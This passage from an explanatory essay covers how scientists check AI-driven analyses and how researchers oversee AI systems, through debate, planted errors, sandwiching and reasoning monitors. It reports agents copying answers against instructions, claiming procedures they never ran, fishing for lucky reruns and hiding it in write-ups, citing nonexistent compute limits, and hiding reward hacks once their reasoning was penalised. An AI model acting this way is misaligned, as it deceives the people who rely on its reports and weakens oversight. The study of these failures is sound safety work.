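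In 2025 Michael Janssen and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, about how fast the black hole rotates. They estimated the spin of Sagittarius A* at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 0 means no rotation and 1 is the fastest that Einstein's theory allows. Their Bayesian neural networks worked directly from the telescope data, without making an image first. They trained the networks on nearly a million synthetic observations of the two black holes, made by simulating hot, magnetised gas falling into a black hole and adding the effects of the telescopes and the data processing.

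On simulated data kept back for validation, the networks' error was 0.3% for M87 and about 10% for Sagittarius A*. The posteriors were wider for the real observations than for the simulated ones, which is better than false confidence but suggests that the real data were harder to interpret. The result was also sensitive to the polarisation of the radio waves (the direction in which they vibrate), which varies over time in this source.

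Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on this black hole, was interested in the approach but doubted the result. He worried that the poor quality of the data could have biased the networks, and warned against expecting AI to make up for it.

The simulations are another reason for doubt. Doboszewski and Elder report that the collaboration tested its simulations of Sagittarius A* against 11 observed properties, such as its size, its brightness and how much it flickers. None of the standard models matched all 11, though two matched the nine that don't measure variability. Six less conventional models seemed to match everything at first, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran the simulations for longer. Nobody knows whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the computation is too coarse. For M87, however, a clear group of models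 fits the observations.

This is model misspecification that the researchers already know about. The simulations misrepresent how the source varies over time, and the spin estimate depends partly on a signal that varies over time. Janssen and colleagues may still be right, because a simulation that flickers too much can relate spin to the visibilities correctly. But validation on more simulations of the same kind cannot settle whether they are.

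A second team that trained a different network on the same library of simulations would not reveal whether the simulations themselves are wrong. If there is, say, a 30% chance that flaws in the simulations would make any network get the spin wrong, then even when ten networks agree on 0.85, the chance that all ten are wrong is still at least 30%. New observations would reduce errors from noise and from anything unusual about the few nights observed in 2017, but astronomers would need the same simulations to interpret them.

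An independent check would have to determine the spin using different physics. Comparing images with simulations has not revealed the spin even for M87, where Lai and colleagues could estimate the angle from which we see the black hole but not how fast it spins. They see promise in a radio telescope in orbit, which could detect M87's *photon ring*, the thin band of light bent most strongly by the black hole's gravity. The ring's shape depends on the spin much more directly than the glow of the gas does. Some researchers have already claimed to find the photon ring in the existing data, but Doboszewski and Elder list that claim among those that others could not reproduce.

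## When an AI agent does the analysis

Each neural network in the earlier sections did one job, while people chose the data, wrote the surrounding code, decided when the work was finished and wrote the paper. An *AI agent* can do all of this. It is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. For instance, it can write analysis code, run it and revise it after reading the output.

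Astrophysicists already have several such systems. *MAASAI* (2026) presents one for analysing astronomical data and lists others that assess telescope proposals or model the light of blazars, a type of active galaxy. *The Denario project* (2025) describes one that can go from an idea to a finished manuscript, and reports the scores experts gave the system's papers.

Blinding restrains the people who choose the data cuts, and calibration tests a fixed network. When an agent does the analysis, the system being tested also chooses the cuts, and it may choose differently each time it runs. Its training text included the accepted value of the matter density, so it has an expected answer before it opens the data. Testing its coverage is also slow. The agent-run analyses in Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*,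 took about ten hours each, so 1,000 consecutive runs would take about 14 months.

A supervisor who did not watch the agent work sees mainly its report. Moreno and colleagues say that on a cursory reading an expert usually could not tell their agents' reports from a junior graduate student's. That means a cursory reading is a poor way to find mistakes.

### A simulated research group

*Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) describes CosmoEvolve, a system that imitates a research group. One agent acts as the head of the laboratory, holding meetings and assigning tasks. Several "student" agents do the work and can pass parts of it to further agents. Xu and Borrett gave the system public maps of the cosmic microwave background from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile, but no scientific question.

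The agents compared maps made from separate parts of the data and found that the maps agreed to about 1% within each frequency channel. When they compared different channels, the agreement depended on the pair of channels and on the angular scale. They wrote a paper whose title included "scale-cut recommendations", meaning advice on which scales to leave out. Xu and Borrett's plot of the results marks reference cuts at *l* = 1,200 and *l* = 1,500, where a higher *l* means finer detail. The telescope's own team uses the data up to about *l* = 5,000. Because finer scales supply more independent numbers, stopping at 1,500 would discard 91% of the numbers the team could use.

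Reviewers on a site for discussing the agents' papers noted related limitations. Members of the telescope team also objected to how the first version of Xu and Borrett's preprint framed the results. Xu and Borrett state in the revised version that the cuts are not recommendations and that the official analysis includes far more tests and a model of the foreground emission.

The pattern the agents found may well be real. They mistakenly treated a difference between channels as a reason to discard data, when the official team had ways to model that difference. The people who objected knew the official analysis firsthand, and no such group would exist if an agent measured something that nobody had measured before.

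### Reproducing published papers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could reproduce results from 20 astrophysics papers. The researchers divided the papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's authors. An easy task was to count the stars in a catalogue that met four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest, which could take an expert weeks, was to rebuild the gravity calculation of the simulation program Abacus from its published description. The researchers removed the answers from the papers, and an agent got credit for a task only if all its numbers fell within a tolerance set by the authors.

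The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average. Counting only its best attempt at each paper would raise this to 39%, but a researcher who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is best.

Agents often gave up early and wrongly blamed a lack of computing power. Some replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. Experts could spot these substitutions, but Ye and colleagues warn that other people might not. Some agents also claimed to have used procedures they had not carried out. When the researchers left the answers in the papers, some agents copied them against their instructions and scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher.

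These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do much better. *PRBench* (March 2026) set 30 similar tasks from across physics. The best agent scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any paper's results.

### Fifty calculations

By October 2026 agents were doing far better on a different kind of task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, each with an answer that is hard to guess and that a program can check. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less. One problem is to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions that an earlier paper had worked out in five. A coauthor of that earlier paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation, and two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

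| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem and failed only one, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but the specialists rechecked and found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After correcting these, they found that Astra's answers were right. Without web search, it also rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

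Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences between scores mean little. Some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. The specialists had a reason to recheck their work only when Astra disagreed with them. This uneven checking matters less than it would for a measurement with error bars, because two people or programs rarely arrive at the same unguessable number by different mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that regrading by experts exposed broken evaluations, and that the leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated.

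Newer models explain part of the gap between 22% and 98%, but the tasks differ too. Ting and colleagues use Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success, and ill-structured ones, where the researcher must first work out what the problem is. Chandra and colleagues' problems are well structured. Replicating a paper can be ill structured even though the answer is in print, because the paper may not give enough detail to determine how to reach it.

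### Twelve ways to measure one distance

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on stars that contain few heavy elements. These stars are concentrated towards the centre of the Milky Way, and Rix and colleagues measured their spread from it as about 8,800 light-years. The agents found the concentration in every run but could not settle on the distance, because the description left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to exclude those near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small error in the stars' parallaxes.

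A star's parallax is its apparent shift as the Earth goes round the Sun, and its distance is one divided by the parallax. The correction is only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but adding it to a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds reduces the star's calculated distance from 26,000 light-years to about 22,500.

Wang and colleagues ran all twelve combinations of the three options for the stars and the two options for each of the other two choices. The answers ranged from about 7,000 to 11,500 light-years, and one combination gave the published value. The match is weak evidence that Rix and colleagues had used that combination, because twelve answers spread evenly over that range would be about 400 light-years apart, and one would be close to almost any value in the range.

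The agents had read the correction in the paper but did not apply it to the distance until the twelve results showed how much it mattered. In 11 of 13 further astronomy papers, all from *Nature*, Wang and colleagues found at least one gap that prevented a reader from following a single path to the result. Human readers fill such gaps from experience, though perhaps not always correctly. Wang and colleagues' own paper also has gaps. It does not name the language models and has only placeholders for their versions and the number of runs, so readers can learn little from it about any particular model.

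### Research without an answer sheet

Two tests from 2026 gave agents open questions about machine learning. Neither test covered astrophysics, but they show what agents do when no one has told them how to proceed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when they counted just the part within the rules and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

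The agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. A team that picks the highest of ten networks' estimates gets the same kind of false gain. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but anyone who read only the write-ups would have been misled.

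GPT-6 Astra, tested later, got the highest score. But its training data probably included the human-written paper, and the model reimplemented part of that paper's method without attribution.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

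The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text, until one human reviewer could hardly tell what the agents had done.

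Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, which is more encouraging than Owen and Bye's findings. There were few runs, and the models and tasks differed, so it is hard to say how common misleading reports are. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but this seems unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

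In one of these projects, a new experiment briefly seemed to reverse the agent's conclusion. The agent rechecked the statistics and found an error, but like a human analyst, it might not have checked as carefully if the experiment had supported its conclusion. A machine-learning researcher who doubts a result can at least train the model again, but a cosmologist with doubts about an agent's estimate of matter density has to rely on controls that were in place while the agent worked.

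### Freeze the plan before the agent sees real data

Moreno and colleagues tried this in particle physics. Their agents had to write a strategy and test it on simulated or expected data, and were instructed never to open the part of the real data that contained the signal. They then ran the analysis on a random 10% of that data, after which the system stopped and gave a human physicist a summary and a checklist. The agents could analyse the rest only with the physicist's approval.

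One analysis measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau particles, on a scale where 1 is the rate the accepted theory predicts. The first full result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty for the main background instead of using the direct measurement it had already made. With that measurement, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13, close to the published value of 1.01.

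The correction was probably right, since it replaced an arbitrary assumption with a measurement. But the agent made it after seeing the result, and it moved the result from 0.34 to 1.20, closer to the expected value of 1. The original result was not suspicious, because it was below 1 by only about half its uncertainty. Moreno and colleagues report both values and say that a human reviewer should check this kind of sensitivity. A stricter rule would have kept 0.34 as the official result and reported 1.20 as a labelled correction.

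Instructions alone are a weak way to blind an agent. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) told an agent that was rebuilding a published analysis not to use the published numbers as targets. The agent may have complied, but some of Ye and colleagues' agents copied answers despite instructions not to, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit rules about time and length. It is safer to keep the real data on a machine the agent cannot reach until the plan is final.

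A written plan will also miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) sorted 1,120 items from agents' analyses using a fixed list of categories, and about a third did not fit. Freezing the code as well would help, because code must specify every choice before it can run. No known trial compares agents with and without a frozen plan, so nobody knows how much bias freezing one would prevent.

### Keep every run

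Owen and Bye discovered the repeated training runs by reading the agents' records. Moreno and colleagues' system keeps a log, including failed attempts, that agents can add to but not delete from. An analysis takes ten hours on a subscription of about $200 a month, so a researcher could easily run twenty and publish one. The log therefore needs to cover whole runs as well as the steps within a run.

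*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows why the full record is necessary. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Others recalled a published finding from their training instead of analysing the data. The researchers had a language model read the complete transcript of every run, including the code and its output, to check that the reported numbers came from real computations. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed. The checker was one of the four models under test, so it may have missed faults it shares with the others.

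### Mix mock data with the real data

An agent could analyse data without knowing whether they were real, as LIGO's physicists did with the Big Dog. A colleague could prepare ten galaxy catalogues, one real and nine simulated with different matter densities, and ask the agent to analyse them all with the same code. Few human teams would agree to do their work ten times, but an agent can. After the agent had submitted all ten answers, the colleague would reveal which catalogue was real and compare the other nine answers with the densities used in the simulations.

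The mock catalogues should include unfamiliar parameter values. Suppose an agent adjusts its analysis until the answer lies halfway between the true matter density and the familiar 0.30. The analysis will look perfect on a catalogue with a density of 0.30. On a catalogue with a density of 0.40, it will give 0.35, and the error will be obvious if the stated uncertainty is 0.02.

There is no known trial of this with agents. The closest is a step in Moreno and colleagues' system, in which the agent adds an artificial signal to simulated data and checks that its fit recovers the signal. This can find errors in the fit, but the agent already has the answer. A test that mixes a real catalogue with simulated ones would also fail if the agent could identify the real one, perhaps from a file name or from a defect in the real data that the simulator does not reproduce.

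### Rerun the analysis with other agents

Researchers have tested this step more than the others, though mostly outside astronomy. Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. One dataset was about whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of the 29 human teams that had already analyzed it, 20 found significant evidence of bias. The agents disagreed with one another too. On a question about television news and political views, analyses that had passed the check differed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

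The prompt strongly affected the agents' conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were told to search hard for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and a difference remained among the runs that passed the check. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. This suggests that telling an agent what result to expect may do less harm than instructing it to find that result, and that anyone who publishes an agent's result should also publish the prompt.

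*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses 150 agents to test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund and then has them read AI reviews and the five top-rated reports. In physics, Moreno and colleagues repeated their Higgs measurement once with each of two other models. The results were compatible, but one was slightly negative, and one run per model is not enough to separate the model's influence from chance. No known trial has given a cosmological dataset to many independent agents. Wang and colleagues' twelve combinations come closest, but the researchers chose them in advance.

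A cosmologist could use the spread to correct an error bar. Suppose five agents analyse the same survey and report matter densities of 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.34, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. They all have the same galaxies, so the differences come mainly from their choices. The standard deviation of the five values is 0.024. If all five analyses are defensible, a fairer uncertainty for any one of them is

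√(0.02² + 0.024²) = 0.031

This is 50% larger than the agents' own figure. It is probably still too small, because language models learn from largely the same papers and tend to make the same standard choices.

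## Overseeing AI claims that no person can check

An astronomer who doubts an agent's value for the matter density can read its code, test the code on a simulated universe, or compare the value with the one from the microwave background. Someone who asks an AI whether a large program is free of security flaws, or whether another AI is safe to release, may not have these options. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people could not judge unaided. Its researchers lack ground truth, as cosmologists do, so they can reasonably start with the astronomers' checks.

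### Questions with known answers

Coverage can also test an AI's stated confidence. Suppose a supervisor asks an AI 1,000 questions she already knows the answers to, and the AI gives each of its answers a 90% chance of being right. About 900 should be right, give or take 10. If only 750 are, she can read its "90%" as 75% from then on. She should also check that the AI is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because it could pass the first test by stating its average accuracy every time, much as trainZ did with galaxies.

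A cosmologist can test a model on new simulated universes, with parameters close to those inferred from the real data. Someone supervising an AI can test it only on questions that people have already answered, which are probably easier than the ones the supervisor needs help with. An AI might state 90% confidence on both kinds of question but be right 90% of the time on the answered ones and 60% of the time on the others. The test would then show perfect calibration, even though the AI is overconfident on the unanswered questions.

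Researchers can narrow this gap by *sandwiching*. They choose questions that specialists can answer, and ask non-specialists to supervise an AI on them without the specialists' help. They then use the specialists' answers to judge how well the supervision worked. This method doesn't cover questions that the specialists can't answer either.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer but on which experts can rule something out. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, effectively at random. When the AI is wrong, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it chose the answer the specialist ruled out. Therefore

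error rate = 4 × share of the AI's answers that specialists rule out

Specialists can estimate how often an AI is wrong without knowing any correct answers, if they know what share of wrong answers they can rule out. If they can rule out a quarter of wrong answers, and they rule out 5% of the AI's answers, then the AI is wrong about 20% of the time. This estimate will be too low if the AI tends to choose wrong answers that are hard to rule out. For example, if specialists can rule out only one in eight of the AI's wrong answers, the real error rate is 40%.

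### Planted errors

Astronomers plant signals to find out how many their search misses. A supervisor can plant errors in an AI's work for the same reason. Suppose a colleague adds 50 errors to a long AI-written program and passes it to reviewers, who don't know which errors are his. They find 45 of the 50, and 9 real ones. Their detection rate is 45/50, or 90%, so

estimated number of real errors = 9 / 0.9 = 10

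and probably one real error remains. Chance matters a little, since finding 9 would be unsurprising if there were anywhere from 9 to 12.

The estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the 9 real errors that reviewers caught are just 30% of the total, there are 30 real errors and 21 remain.

One reason to expect this with AI is that companies train models partly on people's judgements of their work, which teaches the models to avoid the errors people notice. Suppose an untrained model would make 100 errors in the program, 50 obvious ones that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 subtle ones that they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every error that reviewers would have caught, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. New, equally able reviewers will find about 4.5 of each kind, or 9 in total. If the planted errors are all obvious, the reviewers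 will catch about 90% of them, so the supervisor will again estimate that there were 10 real errors when there were 50.

A second, separate group of reviewers would help somewhat. If the two groups find errors independently, the total can be estimated by multiplying the numbers each group found and dividing by the number both found. In this example, each group finds about 9 errors and they share about 4.5, which gives an estimate of 18. This would warn reviewers that the first estimate was too low, but it is still far below 50 because both groups tend to find the same obvious errors. Planting real AI mistakes that people discovered late would also help, though nobody can plant the kind of mistake that people have never discovered.

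In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the programs that score models during training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three of them found the objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internal numbers or its training data.

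This is an encouraging sign of what auditors can do with good access. But like the Big Dog, it was a single planted case, so it can't show how often such audits succeed. The researchers had also instilled the objective partly with invented documents about the scoring programs' flaws, so teams could find clues by searching the training data. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

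### Judging the work without knowing the answer

In blinded oversight, the reviewer judges an AI's work without knowing its conclusion or who produced it. The argument for blinding is that knowing an answer can strongly influence people's judgment.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. They first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

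The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, which gave 192 cases in all. Participants answered correctly in 72 of these. In 20 of the 72, the model's replies had included arguments for the right answer. In 40, participants had elicited contradictions in its replies or used the replies to work out the answer. So questioning the model exposed its error in only about a fifth of the 192 cases.

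Half of the participants had first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved towards the model's own answer by about a third less than the others, measured in log odds, and were right more often when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

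An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more hopeful, because people who talked with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants used their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If someone knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the pair will score

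0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, or 80%

without anyone having judged the model's reasoning. This benefit disappears as models come to know everything that their supervisors know.

These results favour showing reviewers the evidence before the answer. In a data analysis, a supervisor can do this by hiding the final number, as cosmologists do. It is harder with a written argument, because the text usually reveals the conclusion and its style may reveal the author. Blinding also doesn't help with AI mistakes that the reviewer cannot see.

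### Debate

In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on people judging claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people as judges and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general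 topic.

| Experiment | Help the people received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 71% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| The same | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| The same | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

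Debate helped people in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. But the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because people who start out wrong more often than right would improve to 50% by tossing a coin. With roughly 90 judges in that group, 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. The weighted vote, which Carro and colleagues calculated afterwards by combining the answers of judges who had watched debates, did better.

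Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. They were overconfident, but their confidence was still informative. A supervisor could act on the confident judgements and send the rest for more work, although only 27.6% of the judgements in this sample were that confident.

When weaker AI models acted as judges, the results were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt oversight that involves no people. However, the larger judges were only somewhat less capable than the debaters and already knew most of the answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a judge would assess claims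 beyond its ability.

Carro and colleagues recount earlier work suggesting that debate beats consultancy when the debaters can quote from a text the judge can't see, but does not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters have no such advantage. A quoted passage gives the judge something to verify, unlike an appeal to expertise.

### Asking other models

Independently repeating an AI's work would mean using a different model. Carro and colleagues tested how much this matters by having panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving their verdicts. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion changed their accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the judges came from five different models, accuracy improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

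The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. A judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold mistaken beliefs, so the models would not make these errors by themselves. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to count the votes of seven copies as seven separate opinions.

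Checking a claim with different models is better than checking it with copies of one model, but different models may all repeat a misconception that is common in their shared training text, so their agreement can add only limited confidence. Varying the method seems more useful. For instance, one model could derive a result from theory and another could test it against measurements the first has not seen.

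### Weak supervisors and stronger models

The experiments so far test whether a judge can find the right answer. Companies also train models on judgements, so it matters what a strong model learns from a supervisor who is often wrong.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured

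gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It did much worse when it had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer.

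The strong model could beat its supervisor because it already had the relevant knowledge, and the labels only had to indicate which task to do. This would not correct the supervisor's consistent mistakes if the strong model could learn to predict them. Human supervisors probably make many such mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improves the scores a weak judge gives a stronger model's answers. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate did best when the games were compared at the same gap in ability between overseer and system. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues review other studies from 2026 that had mixed results. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the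 judge. In another, training by debate produced less cheating than a standard method in which an AI gives the feedback.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers knew the right answers.

### A system that can react to the test

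An AI model may detect a test and behave better during it, or may have learned to pass it during training, whereas galaxies do not change when astronomers test a new method on them.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score with a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

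At the start, the reasoning revealed about 89 of every 100 hacks. If the figures can be combined, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the reasoning revealed 80 of them. A supervisor who relied on the detection rate from an earlier test would have divided 80 by 0.89 and estimated about 90 hacks. She would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

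In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

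Pierre and colleagues could check their repaired network on catalogues they had held back. A supervisor can also hold back tests, but a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, raised this concern in March about Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a company reports good scores on tests of a model's intentions, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests.

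Supervisors can mix test cases into a model's ordinary work, as LIGO's organisers did with the Big Dog, or study what the model does in real use. In a June progress report, METR (2026) put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. It found that agents routinely acted deceptively or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

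### Questions without a simulator

Nearly every check in cosmology uses a simulator, which physicists can write because they have equations for gravity and gas. Most questions people ask an AI have no such simulator. Nobody can write a program that generates the evidence we would see if a reform were going to reduce unemployment, or if a model had no hidden objective. Marks and colleagues could train one model with a hidden objective, but they had no equations describing such objectives in general. The astronomers' methods should transfer much better where people have a good simulator, as engineers do for many electronic circuits.

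Mathematical claims are easier still to check. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97, even if they couldn't have found the factors themselves. Proofs can be almost as easy to check. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody then has to consider the AI's honesty, record or training data to decide whether the proof is valid.

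People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose an AI proves that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" includes 1. The computer will accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may take a page and the proof thousands.

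An empirical claim has no such complete check, but people can divide it into parts that they are able to examine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out what this can guarantee when the checker is a fallible person. The answer depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these happen at most 20% and 10% of the time, a false claim survives one check with a probability of at most 30%, and five independent checks with a probability of at most

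0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400

Independence is again the difficult part, because an AI that has learned which false claims people tend to accept may produce one that passes all five checks for the same reason. Someone also has to supply the 20% and the 10%, which may be unknown for a new kind of claim.

### Whether a good record is enough

People rely on many things they can't check, including thermometers and other people's expertise, because these have worked before. The simplest argument for trusting an AI is that it has also worked before.

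An AI's track record can support a precise claim about how often it causes disasters. If the chance of a disaster on each task were *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a disaster, a supervisor can say with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in 1,000 tasks. METR used a looser version of this argument in March, when it said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

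The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists often aren't justified in assuming this about neural networks. Several networks can do equally well on test data and then behave differently in use, as the wavelet networks did on the real BOSS galaxies. Rare and extreme cases can also be much more common in the world than in a test set. The record of neural networks in general is no better as evidence, because nobody has counted the unpublished failures.

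Duede also argues that scientists cannot trust a network as they trust an instrument. A mercury thermometer works through a physical law, and a simulation carries out a procedure that theory justifies, but a network does neither in a way that people can examine. Duede also thinks a network is unlike a human expert, whom colleagues may presume to be honest and to follow their field's accepted practices. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but holds that philosophers have yet to work out this new kind of justification.

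Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, is more concerned with who is responsible. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. On the view Koskinen defends, this is acceptable because colleagues can be trusted in a strong sense, meaning that they can betray that trust and be held to account. Instruments can fail, but they can't be trusted in this sense. Scientists may still rely on an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it. There may be nobody who understands an opaque network well enough to do that.

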